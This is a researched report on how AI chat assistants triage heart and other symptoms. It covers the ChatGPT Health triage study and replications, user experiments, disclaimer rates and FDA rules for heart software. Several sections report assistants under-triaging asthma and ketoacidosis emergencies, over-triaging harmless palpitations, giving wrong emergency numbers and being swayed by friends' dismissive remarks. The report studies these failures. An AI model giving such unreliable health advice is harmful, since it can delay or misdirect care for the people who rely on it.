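Researchers at Mount Sinai began testing ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI announced it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The team ran each of the 60 cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone else had offered an opinion, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Each time, ChatGPT Health, which then ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, chose one of four levels of urgency.

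Three physicians set the correct answers. Half of the cases had a single correct level, and these produced the results that news reports repeated.

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
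| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers. Of those 33, 28 were about a worsening asthma attack and 5 were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a warning sign in the blood gases but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Neither illness is a heart condition. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* groups the clear heart cases together and reports 22 of 64 answers as too urgent and none as not urgent enough. Readers can work out which heart cases the errors came from using its totals for the other home-care illnesses.

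| Heart case | Correct advice | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palpitations from harmless premature beats, symptoms only | Monitor at home | – | 16 of 16 |
| The same palpitations, with test or examination findings | Monitor at home | – | 4 of 16 |
| New chest pain on exertion | Doctor within 24–48 hours | 0 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery | Emergency department now | 0 of 32 | – |

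The aortic dissection answers come from a separate check of four textbook emergencies, which also included stroke. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for every patient in that check.

The 16 "too urgent" answers about palpitations are easy to defend, because ChatGPT Health had no findings to show that the premature beats were harmless, and the NHS advises seeing a GP about palpitations that keep coming back. When ChatGPT Health did have findings, it usually gave the answer the physicians wanted.

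So the study gives no evidence that ChatGPT Health under-triages heart emergencies. But the evidence that it avoids this mistake is weak, because the 64 answers in which it could have under-triaged came from only two illnesses. None of the 39 scenarios covered AF or palpitations with fainting.

### OpenAI's objection and the replications

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations where they can answer follow-up questions. The test prompt did not allow follow-up questions and required a single-letter answer.

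A later experiment supports part of that objection. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). They changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

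| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| A patient's own style | 20.8% | 50.0% |

Every free-text miss got the label "within 24–48 hours", but many of those answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if another sign appeared. The clinician who checked a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed with the original study that the asthma case was an emergency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the headline rate depends heavily on how researchers measure it. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

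This finding is a good reason to distrust the 52% as an estimate for all assistants. It is less reassuring for someone at home, because about 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care conditional on something the patient still had to check or report. "Call an ambulance if you faint" is correct advice, but a person who lives alone may be unable to follow it.

Results also vary by medical topic. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk answers, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports under-triage in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. These studies give no comparable figure for arrhythmias.

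### When people describe their own symptoms

Conversation made things worse in the largest experiment on whether it improves the advice, contrary to what OpenAI's argument assumes. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Each read a scenario about an illness at home, then chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

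When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

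Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. Someone with palpitations might easily ask the same thing and steer the assistant away from considering a heart problem.

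The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users then named one only about half as often. On average a model suggested 2.2 conditions, only a third of which were correct, and users were poor at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

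The experiment's ten scenarios included no arrhythmia; the closest was pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The models tested are also more than two years old, and current ones are far better at answering medical questions. It is unclear whether newer models would help people more, because the older ones already had the necessary medical knowledge. Simulated patients scored better than the human participants, but their scores barely predicted how real people did. A company that tests its assistant only on simulated patients could therefore miss the problems real users have.

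### Questions the assistant does not ask

When a patient leaves out details about their symptoms, a doctor asks for them, but chat assistants often don't. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, gave 11 models 269 patient messages and classified each reply as a request for information, self-care advice, non-urgent care or urgent care. In 74 of the messages, the patient had not said enough to choose a level of care. With no special instructions, the models asked for the missing information in only 19% of those cases. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised that to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away.

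This weakens OpenAI's objection, because a conversation can correct a poor first message only if somebody asks the right question, and a user who already has an answer may stop there.

Google has tested whether an assistant diagnoses more accurately when it leads the conversation. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users who had symptoms to five versions of an assistant built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user guide the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and four interviewed the user before offering possible diagnoses. Among people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate. A fixed list of a doctor's standard questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own. The study measured diagnosis, not urgency, and relied on diagnoses that users reported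 themselves. Still, it suggests an easy improvement, which is for an assistant to ask everyone who mentions palpitations whether they have chest pain, breathlessness or faintness, and whether the palpitations are still going on.

Even a correct warning can be hard to find. Hua and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 what to do about feeling dizzy. The reply began with advice to sit down and sip water, followed by a long list of reasons to call 911 and then common harmless causes. The question of whether the user had chest tightness or slurred speech came only at the end. Every part was reasonable, but a dizzy person would have had to read it all to find the question that mattered. Long chats may make this worse, since a warning from an early reply scrolls out of sight. CARE-Bench cannot test this because its cases have at most three messages.

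Other people's opinions also sway the advice. In the ChatGPT Health test, some patients added a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and others passed on a false alarm. In borderline cases, where two adjacent levels of urgency were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with either kind of remark and 3.3% without. Only about half of all the shifts were toward less urgent care, and nearly all the answers that followed a remark stayed within the acceptable range. In clear cases, the remarks had no significant effect. The danger is therefore greatest for people with ambiguous symptoms whose family or friends dismiss their concerns, as is true of many people with palpitations.

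### What false alarms cost

An assistant could avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone to hospital, but it would then send people who don't need to go. The table shows how differently three models in CARE-Bench balanced these two errors when given no special instructions.

| Model | Urgent cases it did not call urgent | Other cases it called urgent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% (8 of 51) | 18.3% (40 of 218) |
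| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% (10 of 51) | 10.1% (22 of 218) |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% (23 of 51) | 2.8% (6 of 218) |

GPT-5.5 recognised 29 more urgent cases in every 100 than Gemini Pro and raised about 16 more false alarms per 100 other cases. If a missed urgent case is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold formula implies that GPT-5.5 gives better advice whenever more than about 1 in 400 users needs urgent care. This overstates GPT-5.5's advantage, because Gemini Pro would still have told some of the urgent patients it missed to see a doctor. The cases are also reconstructions, which GPT-5.5 helped write and score.

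Each false alarm is a small burden, but they add up. In the Japanese study of home ECG monitors, doctors confirmed AF in only 13% of the people who got a "possible AF" result. If everyone with that result had booked a visit, nearly seven appointments would have been needless for each case found. Those extra visits are worthwhile if finding AF early prevents a stroke, but not if the AF is brief and would never have caused harm.

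Unnecessary referrals to emergency care can also harm other patients. Hua and colleagues point to research linking crowded emergency departments with delayed care and worse outcomes. They also cite hospital studies of alert fatigue, in which staff who get too many low-value warnings start to override them. Users may well start to ignore an assistant that tells them to call an ambulance every time they mention their pulse.

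C should also include worry, which can produce more readings to worry about: anxiety raises the pulse, the watch records the rise, and the user has a new reading to ask about. The F grade that ChatGPT Health gave a healthy newspaper columnist led to a conversation with his doctor and an extra blood test. Good advice can also calm people. Cheng (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues in which a dedicated symptom-assessment platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. That platform was built for triage, so the result may not apply to general chat assistants.

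### The argument from access

Many people who ask a chat assistant about their heart can't easily ask a doctor. In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited by Hua and colleagues, 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. According to OpenAI figures reported by Digital Health Insights, about 70% of health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. Fortune (2026) expected more Americans to turn to ChatGPT after health insurance subsidies expired.

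An assistant's advice should be compared with what these people would have done without it. Suppose 20 people have a serious heart problem, and the assistant's advice gets 12 of them to hospital. If only 8 would have gone without it, the advice has helped 4 more get there, but if 15 would have gone, it has kept 3 at home.

The Oxford experiment is the best evidence on how assistants compare with web search, because its control group could search the web. Assistants in 2024 did no better than search at getting people to choose the right level of care. The argument that assistants improve access to advice was therefore weak then for anyone with an internet connection and a good health website, though it may be stronger now that models are better. The experiment did not test people who had no access to advice, whom an assistant would probably help most.

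Poor access to care also makes wrong advice more harmful. Waiting is riskier for someone an hour from a hospital, and an unnecessary visit costs more for someone without insurance. An assistant that knows the user's circumstances could take both into account. In the ChatGPT Health test, mentioning problems with insurance, transport or work did not significantly change the advice. That is reassuring about fairness, but the patient may still be unable to afford to follow it.

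Nurse telephone lines and out-of-hours doctors are a better option than AI assistants where they exist. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the Oxford and ChatGPT Health studies, Ranji judges that human clinicians are still better at real-world triage.

### How a handoff can work, and where it fails

Referring someone to a clinician helps only if they reach one who has the right information. Most users of chat assistants have no clinical team like the one in the EQUAL trial, so the assistant has to help them find the right service and gather the information the clinician will need.

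A useful handoff note for the 58-year-old with the "inconclusive" ECG would fit on half a page. It would list the time of the alert, his pulse at that moment, whether he had chest pain, breathlessness or faintness, how long any palpitations lasted, his medicines and any family history of heart disease. He would attach the ECG so that a cardiologist could read it. The Victorian Department of Health similarly requires referring doctors to give details of all relevant symptoms. The note would also say how often symptoms occur, because NHS Scotland chooses a 24-hour recorder for daily symptoms and a 48- to 72-hour one for symptoms several times a week.

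A written summary can mislead the clinician as well. If the assistant leaves out a blackout that the user mentioned in passing, or includes a medicine from an outdated record, the doctor starts with an inaccurate history. The user should read the summary before the doctor does, and the doctor needs to ask the questions again. A clinician who takes over the case takes on a legal duty to the patient, which an assistant's summary does not fulfill.

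Assistants can get simple details wrong when directing users to emergency help. In one Oxford conversation, a model gave a British user part of a US phone number and then recommended Australia's emergency number. ChatGPT Health had a banner linking people in a mental health crisis directly to the US suicide and crisis lifeline, but it appeared unpredictably. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. Across 14 versions of such cases, it appeared in only 4. A similar banner for chest pain or fainting would need testing with the kind of data connected users supply, because normal readings could suppress it in the same way.

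After telling a user to go to a clinic or emergency department, an assistant usually has no way to check whether they went, found the clinic closed or decided to wait. A nurse on a telephone line can call back. An assistant that can send unprompted messages could ask the next morning whether the user has seen anyone and whether the symptoms have returned, but a user who collapsed overnight won't answer, and the assistant has no one else to contact.

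## What disclaimers say, how often they appear and whether users heed them

Because an assistant usually can't follow up on its advice, the user needs to know how far to trust it. Companies try to convey this with disclaimers. General disclaimers have become rare in answers, and experiments give little reason to think users pay them much attention. Specific warnings look more promising, though little of the evidence comes from medicine.

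### Contract terms, standing notices and warnings in the answer

Disclaimers take three forms. A contract term is a clause that users accept when they open an account, and it may matter in a lawsuit even if they never read it. A standing notice is text on a screen or help page that is the same for every user and question. A warning in the answer is a sentence that the model writes in its reply. Only this third form can be specific to the user, such as a warning to the 58-year-old man with the "inconclusive" ECG that his recording can't rule out a heart attack.

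Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), people use the output at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 or a year's payments for the service, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. The terms also forbid using output about a person to make medical decisions about them. Read literally, this would stop users from acting on an answer about their own pulse, which the health feature invites people to ask about.

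OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, add that the company does not intend its services for the "diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". They also tell customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version for medical organisations, not to use it to analyse ECG waveforms. The clause for everyone else doesn't mention ECGs, so the explicit ban covers clinicians, who could often spot a bad reading, but not members of the public, who can upload a picture of a tracing but usually couldn't tell if the reading was wrong.

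On its help page, OpenAI describes Health in ChatGPT as "designed to support, not replace, medical care". It tells people with urgent symptoms to seek immediate professional help, but doesn't list any of those symptoms.

### How specific the current notices are

Apple's wording for its ECG app is much more specific. Apple warns that the app "cannot detect a heart attack" and explains each result separately. A "sinus rhythm" result, for example, "doesn't mean that you're healthy". Apple advises people to talk to a doctor after a first AF result, or if they feel unwell, whatever the app shows. In its explanation of an AF result, Apple gives no time limit for seeing the doctor and doesn't mention that the label can be wrong, although premature beats often caused false AF labels in its own tests.

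Oura Advisor is an AI coach that uses a large language model to answer questions about data from an Oura ring. Oura states that the ring "is not a medical device" and that Advisor "may occasionally generate unexpected responses". The second warning appears in the troubleshooting section, next to advice about a lost internet connection. Oura also asks users not to change their medication, nutrition or workouts without first consulting a doctor. Since November 2026, however, Advisor has offered plans of up to seven days for sleep, activity and stress, so a user who followed this notice would have to consult a doctor before starting a new exercise plan.

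Google warns in the terms covering its Health Coach, dated May 19, 2026, that AI content "may contain errors or inaccuracies" and may not draw on a person's complete health profile, and that users rely on it at their own risk. In a medical emergency, Google tells people to stop using the service and consult a medical professional, which is vaguer than telling them to call an ambulance.

WHOOP's *Submit a Request* page first states that WHOOP is "not a medical device", then describes its ECG and irregular rhythm features as medically regulated. Regulators don't judge a product by a disclaimer alone. The notices for those two features are more useful because readers can tell whether the limits apply to them. Neither feature is for people under 22, the ECG is not for people with a known arrhythmia other than AF, and the rhythm alerts are not for people who already know they have AF.

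### How often models' answers carried a disclaimer

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often the models themselves added a disclaimer. They collected 500 medical questions that people search for online, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images. Between February and April 2025, they submitted each item three times to models released from 2022 to 2025, with prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated outright that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

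| Release year of the models | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure is less reliable because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The final figure is better supported, since GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 produced no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced them in about 2% of answers. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 5.2% of those about test results and 4.8% of those about emergencies, the two categories closest to a question about a heart reading.

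Sharma and colleagues report that the share of AI answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 26.9% of answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin images. The other three 2025 models were at or near zero, so the average across all four is about 10%. That is still a large decline, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did not follow it. The images included no ECGs.

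### Why other studies find far more disclaimers

No one appears to have repeated this test on the models of late 2026, and studies with other questions and definitions give very different rates. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 queries from real patients to four models in July 2025 and counted both advice to see a professional and statements of the model's limits. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten newer models on low back pain, and *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested three older ones on children's hip X-rays.

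| Study | Questions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | Medical questions in text | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Patients' queries in text | 97% (advice to see a professional) |
| *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* | Back pain, text | 82.8% |
| The same | Back pain, images | 28% |
| *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* | Hip X-rays | 60.0% to 96.9%, depending on the model |

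Much of the gap between 0.97% and 97% comes from how studies define a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers, but Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers told the patient plainly or urgently to see a professional. Such a referral is probably more useful than a reminder that the software isn't a doctor.

The definition of a disclaimer can't fully explain the difference in rates, because the hip study also counted explicit statements that the model could not diagnose or advise. These appeared in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, while Sharma and colleagues found rates of only 1% to 2% for some of OpenAI's late-2024 models on chest X-rays and skin images. The studies used different prompts and model versions, and either could have affected the rates.

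The back-pain study is the most relevant to someone who uploads a tracing. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert included disclaimers in 84% to 100% of their text answers but in none of their answers about images. But each model answered only five image questions, and a model that added disclaimers to 30% of its image answers would include none in a set of five about one time in six.

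### Possible reasons for the decline

Sharma and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained their models, so they could only suggest causes. Developers may have put fluent, engaging conversation ahead of caution. They may also have made models more careful with images at first because reading them was a new ability in 2023. The researchers also found that more accurate models added fewer disclaimers to image answers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models tend to be more accurate, so release date may explain most of the correlation.

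Training may also play a part. Companies tune models on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer a reply without a stock sentence about being an AI. If models replaced that sentence with advice to see a cardiologist, the decline in disclaimers did less harm than it appears. The results of Reis and colleagues fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because their test covered only one point in time.

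### Whether general notices change what people do

A small exploratory survey suggests that the position of a disclaimer matters little. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. The 378 ratings averaged 3.94 out of 5 for trust, and medical paragraphs scored highest at 4.15.

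Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 for bold text, 3.26 for the banner and 3.23 for small type, and these differences were not statistically significant. People who saw no disclaimer still gave an average of 3.12, which casts doubt on asking people whether a warning affected them. The survey did not test whether participants could recall the wording. Some took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one reported more confidence in the information because of it.

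Behaviour is better evidence than ratings of whether users heed disclaimers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and answered again for a possible bonus. One group saw the plain advice, and the others saw it with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or as hints without a final answer.

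All three changes made people less likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Only the disclaimer helped people judge when to follow it, and only on the logic questions. Participants' confidence also tended to rise more when they chose wrongly whether to rely on the advice.

General distrust can be harmful because it also leads people to ignore correct advice. Suppose an assistant tells 100 people how soon to seek care, and 80 of the answers are right. If a notice cuts the share of people who follow the advice from 90% to 80%, 2 fewer people follow wrong advice (18 falls to 16), but 8 fewer follow correct advice (72 falls to 64), and some of those 8 may need an ambulance. Distrust does little harm when a chat assistant reads an ECG picture, because the assistants in the published tests hardly beat guessing. An ideal notice would reduce trust in the reading without reducing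 trust in the advice to call for help, but a general disclaimer can't separate the two.

The experiment may also overstate how well disclaimers work for heart questions. Participants had already tried each question themselves, so they could compare their own answer with the advice, whereas few people with an AF alert can read their own tracing.

### Specific statements of uncertainty

People respond strongly to how certain an individual answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

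| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These differences are far larger than any in Todkar's survey, though the two studies asked different things. In the middle of the table, "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 percentage points apart, although they mean almost the same. Every share is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so chance may explain part of that gap. A doubtful phrase is still a crude tool, because a reader who hears "maybe" may dismiss a correct answer.

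A warning helps most if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose 20 of an assistant's 100 ECG answers are wrong, roughly ChatGPT-5's error rate in the Göttingen test. If all 100 carry a warning, readers can't use it to tell which 20 are wrong. If a warning appears on 12 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones, half of the answers with a warning are wrong, compared with 8 of the other 76, or about 11%. But readers may be reassured by the lack of a warning, even though some of those answers are wrong.

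Models don't reliably place their warnings on the answers most likely to be wrong or harmful. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented eye cases, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful. Sharma and colleagues found more disclaimers on high-risk images, such as suspicious mammograms, than on low-risk ones, but risk there refers to how serious the disease might be rather than how likely the answer is to be wrong.

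Software could estimate how uncertain a reading is by interpreting the same tracing several times and reporting any disagreement. This would catch some errors, but not when an assistant repeats the same wrong answer, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did in the test described earlier. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words changed reliance least. They point out that such highlights show uncertainty about individual words rather than meaning, which most readers would not know.

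### Whether every answer should carry a disclaimer

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. They argue that without one, people may mistake a fluent answer for advice that a clinician has approved. According to MIT Media Lab, Pat Pataranutaporn warned in The Guardian that missing disclaimers can lead people to trust health information too easily. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* criticizes the AI summaries above Google's search results. Google had said that these summaries tell people when to seek expert advice.

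The opposing argument is that people stop noticing a sentence they see under every answer. The same can happen with advice to see a clinician. In the test by Reis and colleagues, 88% of GPT-4o's answers (about 200 of 227) told patients plainly or urgently to see a professional, but only 150 queries were of intermediate or high urgency. At least 49 of the 77 low-urgency patients must therefore have received the same advice, although the raters thought online advice was enough for them at first. There is still little evidence that repetition makes warnings about AI health answers less effective. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* recommended long-term studies of how people's reactions to warnings change.

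Critics also suspect that the notices serve companies more than users. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Oliver Roberts, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, called OpenAI's terms "just a shift in liability" and said he did not know whether they would be sufficient. A $100 liability cap in a contract does not help users understand an ECG, whether or not a court upholds it.

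None of these studies measured whether people delayed care because an answer lacked a disclaimer, so the harm from leaving out a general one remains unproven. The case for specific warnings is stronger, since they can tell the reader what to do. Companies may as well keep a general notice on the screen, since it takes little effort, but they shouldn't count it as protection for users.

### A better notice for a possible-AF tracing

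Suppose a watch has labelled a 30-second tracing "AF", and the wearer asks an assistant what it means. A typical poor notice, invented here, might read:

> This response is for information only and is not medical advice. AI can make mistakes. Please consult a healthcare professional with any concerns.

All of it is true, and it would fit a question about a rash equally well. The wearer still doesn't know whether to call someone tonight or next month. A more useful version would be:

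A disclaimer for a watch recording labelled "AF" (atrial fibrillation) could begin by telling users to call emergency services immediately if they have chest pain, trouble breathing, faintness, a racing heartbeat that won't stop, a drooping face, weakness in one arm or slurred speech. It could then explain that the watch recorded the heart from one angle for 30 seconds, that its software assigned the label, and that extra beats, which are usually harmless, can cause the same label. It could also state that the assistant has not measured the tracing, that a clinician needs to read it to tell whether the user has AF, and that the tracing cannot rule out a heart attack or a stroke. Users who feel well could be told to contact their doctor that week, even if their next recording is normal, and to send the tracing, the time they took it and a note of anything they felt. The disclaimer could also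 warn them not to start or stop any medicine because of the result.

The emergency signs come first because a frightened reader may not finish the text. The line about a normal second recording is included because AF comes and goes, and a "sinus rhythm" result an hour later could persuade someone to cancel the appointment. iPhone users can export the tracing as a PDF to send to a doctor.

Parts of the notice would have to change with the case. If the assistant had run software on the raw signal, it should say so and give the result. Someone whose doctor has diagnosed AF needs to know when to seek help for a new episode, not that they might have the condition. The notice is also much longer than the one it replaces, which is acceptable only if it appears with AF results and not under every question about a pulse.

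Nobody has tested this wording. A trial could randomly assign people with a first AF label to see one of the two notices, then count how many sent the tracing to a doctor within a week and how many with emergency signs called for help.

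## When heart software counts as a medical device in the United States

Before a company can sell Americans software that finds AF in an ECG, it has to test the software and show the FDA the results. A general-purpose chat assistant will also identify AF in a photo of an ECG, but as far as the public record shows, it has had no such review. Products that do the same job can differ in legal status because that status depends mainly on what the maker intends the product to do.

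A lawyer would first ask whether the product meets the legal definition of a device, and then whether an exclusion applies. If none does, the next questions are whether the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules and, if it does enforce them, what the maker must prove.

### Intended use and the evidence for it

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. Software alone can qualify. Regulators call it "software as a medical device" if it has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a hardware medical device.

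Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA looks for a company's objective intent, which can be shown by its statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. The company's own declaration of what it intends therefore doesn't settle the matter. An advertisement promising to catch AF early would be strong evidence, as would a screen that sorts heartbeats into "normal" and "AF", even if the company never advertised it. The FDA may also consider a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it does not advertise. But if a device is already authorised, merely knowing that health professionals use it in some other way is not enough to show that the company intends that use.

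### What Congress excluded in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed five kinds of software from the definition of a medical device: software for running a healthcare facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping electronic patient records, storing or displaying medical data, and supporting clinical decisions.

The exclusion for storing and displaying data covers a phone that stores an ECG and shows it on screen. It does not cover software that interprets the data, such as an assistant that explains what a tracing shows about someone's heart.

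The exclusion for decision support looks more promising for a chat assistant, since advice on a diagnosis is what it often gives. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation on guidance issued that January, sets out four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a "pattern or signal" from equipment that measures the body.
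2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, some test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A consumer tool that reads heart tracings fails the first criterion because it analyses a signal, and the third because its user is not a professional. An assistant that judges a patient's palpitations from typed symptoms alone analyses no signal, but it still can't use this exclusion because it fails the third criterion. Congress wrote the exclusion for software whose user has the training to notice a bad recommendation. The FDA similarly treats an app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes as a device, because its users are patients and the decision is urgent.

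But software that fails these criteria isn't necessarily a device, because an exclusion only matters for software that meets the definition. A web page about AF also has no medical professional as its user, but it isn't a device because its publisher does not intend it to diagnose anyone.

### When repeated measurements become a pattern

The meaning of "pattern" in the first criterion matters for watches because they produce long series of readings. The FDA's January 2026 guidance defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal. Separate readings taken now and then, such as blood pressure at each clinic visit, generally do not form a pattern by themselves. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls this wording more a clarification than a change, because the 2022 version already recognised a continuum between a single sample and continuous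 sampling.

The guidance gives no cut-off in hours or days, but the examples in the FDA presentation narrow the possible range. All the software below is for professionals, and the FDA told viewers to assume that it meets any criterion the agency did not mention.

| What the software does | Data it uses | Does it analyse a pattern? | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts hospital admission for heart failure | Daily heart rate, blood pressure and similar readings from a wearable | No objection on this ground | Device, because the output is specific and urgent |
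| Warns that a patient is deteriorating | Hourly heart rate and blood oxygen | Yes | Device |
| Warns of possible low blood sugar | Glucose every 30 minutes | Yes | Device |
| Identifies possible heart attacks | ST changes written in an ECG report, plus blood tests | No objection on this ground | Device, because the output is specific and urgent |
| Estimates the future risk of cardiovascular events | Weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
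| Estimates the same risk for the next 24 hours | The same | No | Device, because the decision is urgent |

The FDA seems to treat daily readings differently from hourly ones. In the heart attack example, the software works from a written description of the ECG, which the FDA does not count as analysing a signal. It does count detecting an arrhythmia on the ECG itself, or measuring the repeated waves. The same distinction applies between a user who types "my watch said possible AF" and one who uploads the tracing.

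A consumer assistant fails the third criterion however often its data arrive, so none of this brings it within the exclusion. These points matter more for versions sold to clinicians. The first criterion may well be why OpenAI bans analysing ECG waveforms with ChatGPT for Healthcare, since the ban helps the company argue that its professional product stays within the exclusion.

### The general wellness policy

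Consumer heart products are more likely to qualify for the lifestyle exclusion. Software is not a device if its maker intends it only for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The exclusion does not cover hardware. The law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the FDA instead uses enforcement discretion for wellness hardware, meaning it chooses not to apply the rules. A watch combines hardware and software, so its maker may need both the exclusion and enforcement discretion.

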